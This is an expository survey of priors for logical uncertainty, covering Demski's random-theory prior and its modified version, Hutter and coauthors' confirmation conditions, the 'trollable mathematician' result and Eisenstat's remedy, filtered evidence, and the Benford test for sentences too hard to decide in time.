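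*All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers coherence with respect to a logic of provability, which extends truth tables with rules for statements of the form "PA proves A". A program can decide what follows from what in this logic, so a computable prior can be coherent with it. Such a prior is certain that whatever PA proves is true, a principle that PA cannot prove in general. But it is still propositionally coherent, so its log loss on the theorems is unbounded.

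The results assume a single prior that changes only by conditioning. A reasoner can instead use its computing time to revise its probabilities in other ways. *Inductive Coherence* proposes a requirement on such a reasoner's probability for the nth sentence at the nth stage of computation, so the requirement cannot apply in this form to a single prior. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems, these probabilities must approach 1, even if the proofs are far too long to find in time. *Logical Induction* requires the limit of the changing probabilities to give a positive joint probability to any consistent theory that a program can list, including PA. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* argues that the probabilities in this framework must change, because a trader who risks only a bounded amount could make unlimited profits against constant ones.

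## Priors built by generating random theories

Completing PA from a fixed list of sentences gives a coherent prior with only one world, because the order of the list determines the truth value of every sentence. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) instead takes the sentences in a random order. Each run produces a complete, consistent theory, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that this theory includes it.

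Demski first considers using Solomonoff's universal semimeasure, with the nth bit of a sequence recording whether the nth sentence is true. But the semimeasure doesn't depend on what the bits mean, so it would still give some probability to not-A after the reasoner had accepted A. Its programs also print bits in order, while the consequences of a set of axioms become known in whatever order their proofs are found.

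### Drawing sentences

Demski's process draws sentences from a random grammar, which picks each symbol with a fixed probability. Longer sentences therefore tend to have lower weights. Hahn restates the process with a simpler rule that makes a sentence's weight proportional to 2^(−length). The process has three steps:

1. Draw a sentence at random.
2. Keep it if it is consistent with the sentences kept so far, and discard it otherwise.
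3. Go back to step 1, and continue forever.

With probability 1, a run eventually keeps either A or not-A. If the process draws A and discards it, the kept sentences already imply not-A, so the process will keep not-A when it draws that sentence.

The resulting prior is coherent. A theorem never contradicts a consistent set of sentences, so every run eventually keeps it, and its probability is 1. If A and B can't both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), because no run keeps both and every run that keeps "A or B" eventually keeps one of them. Starting each run with PA's axioms in the kept set makes the prior coherent with respect to PA.

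A sentence gets probability from its own weight and from the weights of sentences that imply it. Suppose only three sentences bear on A: A itself with weight 0.04, not-A with weight 0.02, and "B and not-A" with weight 0.01. Whichever is drawn first decides whether A is accepted, so P(A) = 0.04/0.07, or about 0.57. Every consistent sentence has a probability at least as large as its weight, since it might be the first one drawn.

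### Where the process needs an oracle

No program can carry out step 2. A program can search for a contradiction, but the search never ends if there is none. An oracle for the halting problem would immediately determine whether there is one.

Demski replaces the oracle with a time limit. In round t, a program draws sentences one at a time. After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for time t and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. The round ends when the program draws A or not-A. The fraction of rounds that end with A approaches P(A), because every contradiction has a finite proof and the program misses fewer of them as t grows.

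This makes the prior limit-computable, but no program can compute it. A finite set of PA's axioms is enough to prove the result of every calculation that ends. The conjunction of those axioms is a single sentence with positive probability, so a program that computed the prior could also condition on that sentence. It could then separate the sentences those axioms prove from the sentences they refute. The program Contrary rules this out for those axioms, just as it does for PA.

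### Drawing programs

PA has infinitely many axioms because its principle of induction is a template that gives one axiom for each property the language can express. Under each axiom, if 0 has the property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. No consistent sentence in the language of arithmetic implies all of these axioms. If Demski's process starts without PA, it needs infinitely many draws to collect them all, and at any point it may draw the negation of an axiom it still lacks.

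*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: A Modification to the Demski Prior* describes a version that Demski and Benja Fallenstein helped to develop. It feeds random bits to a universal computer and reads the output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. The process keeps the whole list if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discards the whole list. If some program of k bits lists the axioms of PA, the first draw is that program with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so PA as a whole has at least that probability. The ability to give positive probability to some infinite lists is the key advance over the original, according to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*.

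The modified process also needs an oracle to check consistency. A program can approximate the process by running each drawn program for a limited time and then searching the output for contradictions. In round t, the published procedure searches for a number of steps equal to a tower of t twos, which is 65,536 in round 4 and 2^65,536 in round 5.

*Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better Than the Original* explains why the original process can't always achieve the same thing by drawing the single sentence "every sentence that program T outputs is true", in a language that can express it. If the original process has already drawn the negation of that sentence, it must reject the sentence itself. The modified process can keep "T outputs a false sentence" and later still keep everything T outputs. In the resulting worlds, T outputs a false sentence only at a step numbered by one of the extra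 elements beyond the ordinary numbers.

### Learning that all ravens are black

In both versions of Demski's prior, the probability that all ravens are black can stay below 1 however many black ravens the reasoner sees. Let F(n) say that the nth raven is black. The sentence "0 has F, and x + 1 has F whenever x does, but some x lacks F" implies F(0), F(1) and so on, but contradicts "every x has F". It is consistent as long as the axioms don't include induction for F, so it has some positive probability v. If "every x has F" has prior probability u, its probability after any number of black ravens is at most u/(u + v), which is 0.75 when u = 0.03 and v = 0.01. The probability that the next raven is black still approaches 1, because the prior probability of n black ravens in a row never falls below u.

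Demski acknowledges this behaviour, and says it fits the semantics of first-order logic but seems undesirable in other cases. Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther set out to avoid it in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*. They use higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals, and impose two conditions on the prior:

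- The Gaifman condition limits the prior to worlds in which any exception to a universal sentence has a name in the language. 
- The Cournot condition, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Cournot, gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in at least one such world.

They prove that a prior meets both conditions if and only if it can confirm every universal hypothesis that is true in some world of this kind. To confirm a hypothesis means that its probability approaches 1 as the reasoner learns that more and more of its instances are true. One direction of the proof is short. Since "every x has F" implies its instances, its probability given the first n of them is

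P(every x has F) / P(F holds in the first n instances).

The Gaifman condition makes the denominator approach the numerator, and the Cournot condition keeps the numerator above 0, so the ratio approaches 1. For example, if "all ravens are black" starts with probability 0.01, and the first exception is raven n with probability 0.99/(n(n + 1)), then the hypothesis reaches a probability of about 0.50 after 99 black ravens and 0.99 after 9,999.

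Hutter and his coauthors give an easy proof that such a prior exists. They list the sentences that are true in at least one permitted world, choose such a world for the ith sentence, and give it weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. Treating the colour of each raven as a fair coin toss, a seemingly natural alternative, works badly. The next raven is then black with probability one half however many black ones came before, and the prior assigns probability 1 from the start to the claim that some raven isn't black. Hutter and his coauthors conclude that a prior must take account of sentences with quantifiers even if the reasoner only wants to predict the next raven.

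A stronger condition is that every consistent sentence has positive probability. Demski's prior meets this condition, but the condition can conflict with the Gaifman condition. For example, the earlier sentence with an unnamed exception is consistent, but the Gaifman condition requires its probability to be 0.

In a language that names only the ordinary numbers, a prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition gives every arithmetical truth probability 1 once the reasoner conditions on the axioms of PA. The theorem about confirmation therefore describes how a reasoner learns about ravens, but not about numbers. No program can approximate such a prior, even in the limit, because the prior's values determine which arithmetical statements are true.

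Any repair to Demski's prior would have a drawback. Sawin and Demski proved, in a result published by MIRI, that a limit-computable prior that comes to accept every true universal sentence must disbelieve some true sentences of a more complex form.

### Comparing the three priors

| | Demski's original prior | The modified prior | Hutter's construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the weight | Sentences | Programs that list sentences | One world for each sentence that is true in a permitted world |
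| How the weight falls | With the length of the sentence | 2⁻ᵏ for a program of k bits | 1/(i(i + 1)) for the ith sentence on a list |
| "All ravens are black" after many black ravens | Can stay below 1 | Can stay below 1 | Approaches 1 |
| Computability | Limit-computable | Limit-computable | Not limit-computable |
| Multiplicative dominance over priors for observed sequences | None proved | Every computable prior | Not even fair coin tosses |

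Hutter's construction favours simple hypotheses only if the list puts short sentences first. The thousandth sentence is guaranteed a weight of only about one in a million, so moving a hypothesis up or down the list can greatly change how much evidence it needs.

The last row of the table concerns sequences of observations, such as coin tosses. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* adds a new predicate to the language of PA to record them. The process can draw a program that simulates the universal computer on random bits and asserts whatever sequence comes out. These assertions can't contradict PA, because the new predicate doesn't appear in the axioms. If the program is c bits long, the modified prior gives every finite string at least 2⁻ᶜ times its probability under Solomonoff's universal semimeasure, so it also dominates every computable prior.

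The converse fails because another program makes the new predicate encode the truth value of every arithmetical sentence. The modified prior therefore gives positive probability to the set of sequences that describe complete, consistent extensions of PA, while the universal semimeasure gives that set probability zero. A commenter on the post objects that a semimeasure assigns values only to strings, so its probability for a set of infinite sequences depends on how one extends it. The argument works with the natural extension, which counts only runs that print forever.

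For the original prior, Demski only conjectures a weaker relation called exponential dominance. P exponentially dominates Q if P(x) > αQ(x)^β for some positive constants α and β, so P's log loss is at most β times Q's plus a constant. If β is 2, P could have twice Q's loss forever. In the conjecture, P is the original prior and Q is a mixture of programs that print answers in any order, excluding any that contradict themselves. Demski expects an exponent because a sentence describing a random input needs several times as many bits as the input.

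Hutter's construction puts all its weight on a countable list of worlds. Fair coin tosses give each infinite sequence probability zero, so the sequences in those worlds have a total probability of zero, and the construction cannot dominate the coin-toss distribution. The two conditions also allow mixtures with random components, so this limitation comes from the simple example rather than from the conditions.

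### Dependence on the language

All three priors depend on the choice of language or computer. In Demski's original version, adding a symbol that abbreviates a long definition makes every hypothesis that uses it shorter and hence more probable. In the modified version, the choice of universal computer has a similar effect.

Adding vocabulary can stop confirmation from working under the Hutter prior. Suppose we add an operator meaning "the unique thing such that". In a world where exactly one of the extra elements lacks F, "the unique thing that lacks F" names that element. Checking F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on then no longer covers every named thing, and the Gaifman condition no longer excludes this world. Hutter and his coauthors don't know which axioms would prevent this, so they leave the operator out. Sentences that use it can be rewritten without it.

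### Two ways of learning from data

Dominance guarantees that the modified prior learns well if the reasoner conditions on its observations. The reasoner might instead add the observations to the starting axioms and run the process again. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this would fail even for a coin that lands heads 30% of the time.

Programs that make no predictions until late in the sequence cause the problem. A program that guesses every toss at random, with the right frequency of heads, matches a typical run of 1,000 tosses with probability about 2⁻⁸⁸¹. A program that makes no predictions before toss 1,001 can't contradict the earlier data, and needs only about 20 extra bits to specify where it starts. Such programs therefore dominate the prediction for toss 1,001, even though they haven't been tested on any earlier toss. The argument is a sketch and, according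 to the post, doesn't fully deal with programs that predict only some of the tosses.

Conditioning avoids the problem because it keeps a run that draws a silent program first only if the run's later draws produce the 1,000 observed tosses. *Strict Dominance* explains that the earlier post confused these two kinds of update.

### What the limit says about the digit of π

The main objection to all these constructions is that their good properties hold in the limit, while a reasoner has to use the probabilities it has after a finite calculation. All priors coherent with PA agree about the 10^100th digit of π, and differ only on sentences that PA leaves undecided. A post in the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* distinguishes the task of getting good probabilities for sentences that PA can settle, before it is possible to settle them, from the task of choosing the limits for undecided sentences.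 A program could in principle do both, but they are hard to combine because no program can determine which sentences are undecided.

Demski's approximation gives each possible value of the digit a probability before it finds the answer, but those probabilities depend on notation. Suppose only the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" bear on the question, and the program already treats them as mutually exclusive. If all ten are equally long, each gets a probability of one in ten. But the usual language of PA writes 7 as seven successor symbols in front of a 0. If each extra symbol halves a sentence's weight, 0 gets a probability of about one half and 7 gets about 1 in 256. These probabilities would be corrected in the limit, but only after the program had in effect calculated the digit. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) therefore directly addresses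 how to assign good probabilities to sentences that a program has not had time to settle.

Defenders point out that the approximations have some merit before the limit. If the proof of a universal sentence is too long to find, Demski's approximation treats the sentence like any other unproved one, and its probability tends to rise as the program verifies more instances. This resembles how mathematicians treat Goldbach's conjecture more than the limit does, though Demski grants that the claim can't be made precise without further assumptions.

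*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proves that the modified version's approximation is uniformly coherent, which means that its probabilities come to follow simple logical patterns before the program finds the individual proofs. For example, a short program T can list, for each n, the theorem that the 10ⁿth digit of π has exactly one value from 0 to 9. Nothing consistent with PA contradicts any of these theorems, so with probability 1 the process eventually draws T and keeps its whole list. The probabilities of the ten values then add up to nearly 1 for large n, even though the digits themselves are too hard to compute. The proof does not work for the original version, because its first draw might be "not every sentence that T outputs is true".

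Uniform coherence fixes the sum of the ten probabilities but not how the sum is divided, so it allows a probability of nine in ten for the digit 7. It also puts no bound on speed. If T has 1,000 bits, the process needs about 2^1000 draws on average to produce it. *Strict Dominance* conjectures that natural approximations to the modified prior predict badly even when there is time to compute every earlier answer in a sequence before guessing the next one, because programs again gain by withholding output. It also conjectures that the prior would succeed at this task if the reasoner conditioned on the theorems of PA as it proved them, instead of starting with PA's axioms built in.

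## Updating a prior on proved theorems

A reasoner conditions on an observation, such as seeing a black raven, but proving a theorem seems to call for a different update rule. Demski and Scott Garrabrant encountered this problem while working on priors that sample random theories, and Demski describes it in *The Two-Update Problem Part 1*. With such a prior, a reasoner can update on a new sentence by conditioning on it or by adding it to the axioms before the sampling starts. Both methods give the sentence probability 1, but they can give other sentences different probabilities.

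For example, suppose the process draws only from a, not-a, "a implies b" and the negation of "a implies b", each with probability 1/4, and keeps a sentence if truth tables show it is consistent with those already kept. The sentence "a implies b" is false only when a is true and b is false, so it follows from not-a, and a follows from its negation.

| First sentence drawn | a true, "a implies b" true | a true, "a implies b" false | a false |
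|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| not-a | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| "a implies b" | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Negation of "a implies b" | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Total | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

P(a) is 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8. The probability of "a implies b" is also 5/8, and both are true in 1/4 of all runs, so conditioning on "a implies b" lowers P(a) to (1/4)/(5/8) = 2/5. If the process starts with "a implies b" as an axiom, a and not-a are equally likely to come next, and P(a) is 1/2.

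For a finite list of axioms, one could stipulate that adding an axiom means conditioning on it. But the second rule applies again when a program approximates the prior, because each time the program finds a proof, it changes which draws it accepts in a way that is not conditioning.

Paul Christiano's paradox of ignorance suggests that having separate rules for updating on proofs and observations does harm. Suppose "every x has F" is true but PA can't prove it, and a machine checks F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, taking longer each time. A reasoner with little computing power can condition on the early results and become more confident in the generalisation. A reasoner with a lot of computing power has already proved the early cases, so it gives them probability 1 and conditioning on them changes nothing. It has to wait for the slower cases before it can become more confident, so it seems worse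 off for knowing more. Christiano mentions the possible solution of having proofs of cases raise the generalisation's probability as much as observations would, but Demski warns that this is hard to arrange.

*The Two-Update Problem Part 3* considers priors over "backup machines", programs that can revise an earlier answer a limited number of times. Such a machine can produce a complete, consistent extension of PA, so the prior gives logically correct answers positive probability and can be conditioned on them directly. Demski leaves open whether a program could approximate the result.

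### Moving a probability with true theorems

A simpler way to have only one rule is to start with a computable prior that respects truth tables and condition on each theorem as it arrives, as Garber's reasoner does with his added sentences. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone who chooses the order of the theorems, whom Demski calls a troll, can then push the probability of an undecided sentence as low or as high as they like, as often as they like, without stating anything false.

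Let P be a computable, propositionally coherent prior that gives positive probability to every sentence except truth-table contradictions. Let x be a sentence undecidable in PA.

1. Some theorem t has a probability of at most 0.6 given x. Otherwise every theorem would be above 0.6 and every refutable sentence below 0.4, so a program could separate the two, which is impossible.
2. The same argument with "x and t" in place of x gives a theorem u with a probability of at most 0.6 given x and t. Let y be "t and u". Then y is a theorem, and P(y given x) is at most 0.36, which is below 1/2.
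3. Since y is a theorem, so is "x implies y". Learning it removes the worlds where x is true and y is false, and leaves every world where x is false. The odds of x, P(x)/P(not-x), are therefore multiplied by P(y given x), so they fall by at least half.

The argument applies again to the updated prior. If x starts at 0.8, its odds are 4 to 1. Halving them ten times gives odds of 4 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.004.

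The mirror-image step uses a theorem y whose probability given not-x is at most 1/2. Learning "not-x implies y" removes at least half the weight from the worlds where x is false, so the odds of x at least double. Starting from odds of 4 to 1,024, twenty doublings raise the probability of x above 0.999. The troll can then start lowering it again.

Demski credits the argument mainly to Garrabrant, and compares step 3 to a common reaction to the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds that incredible may reasonably lose some confidence in the axiom. The troll uses the same reasoning, but with consequences that seem improbable only because the reasoner has not proved them yet.

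The troll also depends on withholding part of what it knows. Suppose the prior treats each unit as a fair coin toss, and y is a theorem and a new unit. Learning "x implies y" halves the odds of x. Learning y would then remove the worlds where x and y are both false and restore the original odds. A reader of the post asks whether a theorem prover that always followed "x implies y" with "not-x implies y" would keep the probability within a reasonable range. With this prior it would, because the two theorems are together equivalent to y. With other priors, y may be more probable given not-x than given x, and then the pair still lowers the odds of x. Such effects are not guaranteed to cancel in the long run.

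The troll can manipulate the reasoner's probability for a sentence that has a long proof, as well as for undecided sentences. The harm may seem small for undecided sentences, since no proof will ever show the reasoner to be wrong about them. But if the troll pushes the probability of a provable sentence down to 0.004 before the proof arrives, the reasoner loses about 8 bits on it.

### One list for every prior

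The troll doesn't have to look for improbable theorems. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be any list of all the theorems of PA, and let the troll announce "x implies T₁", "x implies T₂" and so on. After n announcements, the original odds of x have been multiplied by

P(T₁ and ... and Tₙ given x).

Conditioning on x produces another computable, propositionally coherent prior, and every such prior has unbounded log loss on the theorems. The probability of the proved theorems given x therefore approaches 0 as more are proved, and so does the reasoner's probability for x. In bits, the log odds of x fall by exactly the log loss that the reasoner would have on the theorems if it assumed x.

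*You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* sketches this argument for a version of the prior that conditions on provability. The factor approaches 0 even when the list follows a simple rule and the reasoner has time to run the program that generates it. Demski had hoped that a reasoner with more computing power than the troll could predict each theorem with probabilities that approached 1 fast enough to keep the factor above 0. He concludes that one has to give up computability, coherence or the ability to become certain of simple patterns.

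A reasoner can still protect itself by proving the theorems before the troll announces them, as long as it doesn't let the troll decide what to prove next. But this does little to address Demski's main worry, which is that the reasoner's own theorem prover could produce theorems in a misleading order without anyone intending it.

### Learning that a sentence is provable

Demski had earlier proposed conditioning on "PA proves y" instead of on y, using a prior coherent with the logic of provability. This doesn't stop the troll, which now targets the sentence "PA does not refute x".

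By a similar separation argument, there is a theorem y such that, given that PA does not refute x, the probability that PA does not refute y is at most 1/2. The troll announces that PA proves "x implies y". In the worlds where PA refutes x, PA proves that implication, so all of these worlds remain. In the worlds where PA does not refute x, the announcement can be true only if PA does not refute y, so at most half of their weight remains. The odds of "PA does not refute x" therefore fall by at least half. Since the prior gives probability 1 to PA refuting no true sentence, x can't be more probable than "PA does not refute x", and repeated announcements drive the probability of x towards 0 as well. Doing the same with not-x drives it towards 1.

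The new rule protects some sentences, because the troll can't use this method to lower x's probability if the prior already gives probability 1 to PA not refuting x. But Demski shows there are undecided sentences for which the prior never rules out either a proof or a refutation. A suitable order of theorems makes the probabilities of these sentences swing forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

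### Whether proofs call for conditioning at all

Demski wanted to condition on proofs to achieve what he calls reflective consistency. A reasoner that revises its beliefs by some other rule might disapprove of how its future self will respond to a proof and want to change the rule. A month after the post about predicting trolls, he wrote in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* that this argument was weaker than he had thought.

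He had run together two kinds of approval. A reasoner might approve of its future beliefs because they match its present conditional probabilities on the proof. Or it might trust its future self's judgement, so that

P(A given that my future self gives A probability p) = p.

This trust is enough for the reasoner to approve of the plans its future self will make. The trust requires future beliefs to match present conditional probabilities only if the reasoner can predict exactly how its future self will respond to the proof. A reasoner with limited computing power often can't predict this, because the response may involve calculations it hasn't done. For example, someone can trust the result of a long calculation about a digit of π without knowing what that result will lead them to believe.

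So a reasoner can approve of an updating rule other than conditioning without contradicting itself. This removes an objection to such rules, but it doesn't provide a good rule.

### Eisenstat's remedy

In 2018 Sam Eisenstat found a way to stop the troll while still updating by conditioning. His solution, presented in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, changes what the reasoner conditions on. The prior comes from Demski's process, with truth tables as the only test of consistency. Eisenstat treats the random sequence of sentences as the order in which Nature announces them, where "Nature" is whatever supplies the theorems, such as an automatic prover. If the nth theorem to arrive is s, the reasoner conditions on "the nth announcement is s", which carries more information than s alone.

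In the example with four sentences, suppose the first announcement is "a implies b". Only the third row of the table remains, so P(a) is 1/2. Conditioning on the truth of "a implies b" gives 2/5 instead. Every run that makes a false also makes "a implies b" true, so the truth of the implication is strong evidence against a. The announcement is weaker evidence, because a run can make the implication true without announcing it first. The implication comes first in one third of the runs where a is false and in one fifth of those where a is true.

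Adding "a implies b" to the axioms also gave 1/2. For this prior, conditioning on announcements always gives the same result as adding the announced sentences to the axioms, because once those sentences have been announced, the rest of the run is the same process started with them already in place.

Let m be the distribution from which the process draws, and let it give every sentence positive probability. Suppose the announcements so far, together with the truth tables, leave s undecided. The next draw is s with probability at least m(s), since rejecting inconsistent sentences only makes the consistent ones more likely. So P(s) is at least m(s). In the same way P(not-s) is at least m(not-s). The two probabilities add up to 1, so

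m(s) ≤ P(s) ≤ 1 − m(not-s).

No order of announcements can push s outside this range until truth tables settle it. In the example, a stays between 1/4 and 3/4.

The prior is also computable. At every step, at least one of s and not-s is consistent with the sentences so far, so the next draw settles s with probability at least the smaller of m(s) and m(not-s). A program can therefore calculate in advance how many draws will almost certainly settle s, and compute the probability of each possible run up to that point.

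### Why the order stops mattering

If the announcements never settle a sentence s, the bounds alone would allow P(s) to keep moving within its range forever. Eisenstat's prior also rules this out.

Let w be the smaller of m(s) and m(not-s). Choose a finite set of sentences, including s and not-s, such that the sentences outside it have a total weight below w/1000. At any point, the process is then at least a thousand times more likely to draw s or not-s next than to draw a sentence outside the set. So the chance of drawing an outside sentence before s is settled is less than one in a thousand.

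In all other runs, what happens to s depends only on which combinations of truth values for the finite set are still possible. There are finitely many combinations, and announcements can remove them but never bring them back, so eventually no more are removed. After that, announcements can change P(s) by no more than about one part in a thousand. The same reasoning works for any smaller margin, so P(s) converges.

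The limit depends only on which combinations the announcements eventually remove, so the order of the announcements doesn't matter. If Nature eventually announces every theorem of PA, the remaining combinations are the ones consistent with PA, and the limit is Demski's original prior with PA's axioms built in. A computable reasoner can therefore approach that prior by conditioning with Eisenstat's method. There is no computable bound on how quickly it converges, because such a bound would make the limit computable.

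### Stable but not accurate

The bounds give strong protection only to sentences that the process is fairly likely to draw. The weights under m add up to 1, so fewer than 1,000 sentences can have a weight above 0.001. For all the others, the lower bound is at most 0.001. A troll may be able to move the probability of such a sentence a long way up and down before it settles, and the bounds barely constrain the probability of a long sentence about the 10^100th digit of π.

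Stability also doesn't make the prior accurate. The prior is still computable and propositionally coherent, so its cumulative log loss on the theorems is unbounded when it conditions on their truth. Conditioning on announcements doesn't fix this. If Nature announces the answers in order, the reasoner still incurs about 1 bit of log loss per answer on a version of the program Contrary that is built against this prior.

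The pattern of announcements also has little effect on the prior's predictions. In the prior's model, Nature draws sentences from the fixed distribution m, and truth tables rule some of them out. Even if a particular program has printed a million sentences and Nature has confirmed them all, the prior gives no special reason to trust the next one.

### Learning constraints from theorems

In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Appel tries to extend Eisenstat's prior so that it can learn to trust such a program. The modified Demski prior does this by drawing programs that print infinite lists of sentences. Appel argues that this approach can't be computable, because a program might print s or not-s after any amount of time, so nobody can know in advance how long a run will take to settle s.

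Appel's prior instead draws programs that check sentences. Each takes a list of sentences and has to accept or reject it within a time limit that depends on the length of the list. Consistency with truth tables is one constraint that such a program can express. Trust in a program T is another, since a checker can reject any list that contains both "T prints s" and not-s. The process repeats these steps:

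1. Draw a checker at random, and add it to the pool if it accepts the sentences so far within the time limit.
2. Draw a sentence s, and ask each checker in the pool whether s could come next and whether not-s could. Remove any checker that runs out of time or rejects both.
3. Choose between s and not-s at random, with chances in proportion to the weights of the checkers that allow only s and of those that allow only not-s. Remove the checkers on the losing side.

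The reasoner then conditions on theorems as they arrive, removing each mistaken checker from the pool when a theorem contradicts it. A checker that expresses a real constraint on the theorems is never removed. The total weight of the mistaken checkers falls towards zero, so the real constraints should come to determine what the reasoner expects. Appel describes this and several other good properties as "handwaving" and doesn't prove them.

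This approach is attractive partly because the reasoner no longer needs to obey every truth-table tautology. A quick checker could reject only lists that contain s, some other sentences, and the statement that those other sentences imply not-s. A reasoner with this constraint could have been unsure of the answer to the colouring problem before anyone computed it.

But Appel found a gap in the argument for this constraint. Suppose the list contains a, "a implies not-s", b and "b implies s". These four sentences are inconsistent, but the quick checker may not have detected this, because neither s nor not-s is on the list. When the process draws s, the checker has to reject both s and not-s, so it leaves the pool. If the reasoner simulates enough future draws, it becomes nearly certain that this will eventually happen. It therefore expects that a constraint that has held for every theorem so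 far will stop holding.

Appel suggests letting a run halt when neither sentence can come next, then rescaling the probabilities of s and not-s so that they add up to 1. In a later note, he says the result would still be computable, with very loose bounds on the time needed, but he postpones the proof. He also sees a conflict with predicting sequences, because the method relies on either s or not-s appearing within a known time, while a reasoner may have good reason to think that neither will be announced for a very long time.

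### Evidence that someone has selected

Eisenstat's remedy is a case of a general rule for reasoning about testimony, which is to condition on having been told something as well as on its truth. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the example of a clever arguer trying to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must make only true statements but can leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have.

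Suppose there are ten such signs, and each is independently favourable with probability 0.6 if the box holds a diamond and 0.4 if it is empty. If the buyer picks a sign at random and it is favourable, this multiplies the odds of a diamond by 1.5. An arguer who mentions a favourable sign whenever there is one will mention one for about 99.99% of boxes with diamonds and 99.4% of empty ones, so hearing one from this arguer multiplies the odds by only about 1.006.

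When Demski presented the trollability result, someone at MIRI made the same point using the example of a ball pit. If a person shows you some balls from the pit, their colours are a good guide to the rest only if you know how the person picks them. Similarly, a mathematician who expected a troll to present consequences of x could discount them as evidence. Demski found the idea appealing but had no good way to model it.

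A reasoner who is certain that a speaker tells only truths can't think a series of statements more likely to be spoken than to be true. Suppose the reasoner gives probability 0.01 to the hypothesis that the speaker will go through all the theorems of PA in a particular order. Then it must give at least 0.01 to the first n theorems all being true, for every n. But for a computable, propositionally coherent prior, this probability approaches 0 as n grows. The reasoner must therefore give the hypothesis probability 0, even though a short program could produce everything the speaker would say.

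Demski takes up this kind of conflict in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020). In the discussion of that post, he stresses that each of his assumptions alone allows the listener to have a perfect model of the speaker among its hypotheses, and that the problem comes from combining them. He also accepts a commenter's summary that updating perfectly on both a claim and the fact that the speaker made it could require knowing everything the speaker will say later.

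Eisenstat's prior avoids the contradiction by modeling the speaker very crudely. It assigns probability 1 to Nature being honest, but it also treats announcements as random draws from m, so any particular infinite sequence of them has probability 0. Even after a thousand theorems that all count against x, it treats the next announcement as an ordinary draw from m. This assumption bounds the troll's influence, but it also prevents the reasoner from detecting the troll.

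## Probabilities for sentences too hard to decide in time

Eisenstat's prior stops a troll from moving some probabilities too far, but it doesn't guarantee a probability of one in ten that a digit of π is 7. People choose one in ten because about a tenth of the digits computed so far are 7s. In 2014, Garrabrant proposed a test of whether a program can find such probabilities on its own, as he recounts in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*.

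### The Benford test

Many lists of numbers follow Benford's law, under which the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). About 30.1% of the numbers in such a list start with 1, and about 4.6% start with 9. Mathematicians have proved that the powers of 3 follow this law.

The test in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* uses a very fast-growing sequence of powers of 3. The first term is 3³ = 27, the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. Garrabrant and his coauthors think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of the third term. Let Bₙ be the sentence "the first digit of the nth term is 1". A finite calculation would settle each Bₙ, but not in any reasonable time. A program passes the Benford test if it answers within a time limit and its probability for Bₙ approaches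 log₁₀(2), or about 0.301, as n grows.

That number is right only under two assumptions that nobody has proved. The first is that the sequence follows Benford's law. The result about powers of 3 doesn't prove this, because the sequence contains so few of them. According to the paper, this gap is unimportant, since any other fast-growing sequence that follows the law would do. The second assumption is that no quick rule predicts the digits. It fails for an earlier version of the test, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, which used a sequence whose nth term is a power of 10 whenever n is. Those terms all start with 1, so the right probability for them is 1, however often the other terms start with 1.

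A program could also pass the Benford test by having 0.301 written into it. The generalised Benford test prevents this by requiring the program's probabilities to converge to the right value on every sequence of sentences whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin.

### Irreducible patterns

To define "look like", number all the sentences of the language and let T(N) be a time limit for the Nth one. An infinite set S of sentences is an irreducible pattern with probability p if it meets three conditions:

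1. PA proves or refutes every sentence in S. (The paper uses the standard axioms of set theory, but the argument is the same.)
2. Some program recognises the members of S within the time limit.
3. There is a constant c such that, if a program of k bits selects sentences from S within the time limit, the fraction r of theorems among the first m it selects satisfies

|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m

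for every m from 3 upwards.

The third condition allows as much variation as real coin flips show. The frequency of heads in m flips keeps straying from its long-run value by an amount proportional to √(log log m)/√m (the law of the iterated logarithm), so a tighter bound would exclude real coins. The bound includes the factor k because somebody who tries enough selection rules will find one that happens to pick mostly heads. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, a 100-bit program may be off by up to 0.16 after a million sentences and up to 0.017 after a hundred million.

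Real coin flips meet the third condition with probability 1. The number of programs grows exponentially with their length, but the chance that any one of them breaks its bound shrinks exponentially too. With a large enough c, this chance shrinks faster than the number of programs grows, so the total chance of a violation can be made as small as one likes.

Without the time limit, no irreducible pattern could have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Every sentence in S can eventually be proved or refuted, so a program could search for proofs and refutations and select only the theorems, making r equal to 1. Standard theories of algorithmic randomness generally allow every computable test, so they do not count the sentences Bₙ as random. These sentences can look random only to a reasoner with too little time to work out whether they are true. The same set can therefore be an irreducible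 pattern for one time limit but not for a longer one.

### A first attempt that failed

One way to look for the right probabilities is to imitate Solomonoff induction by drawing random programs and favouring those whose earlier guesses were correct. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes an attempt of this kind that fails the test because it can favour programs for agreeing with their own earlier guesses.

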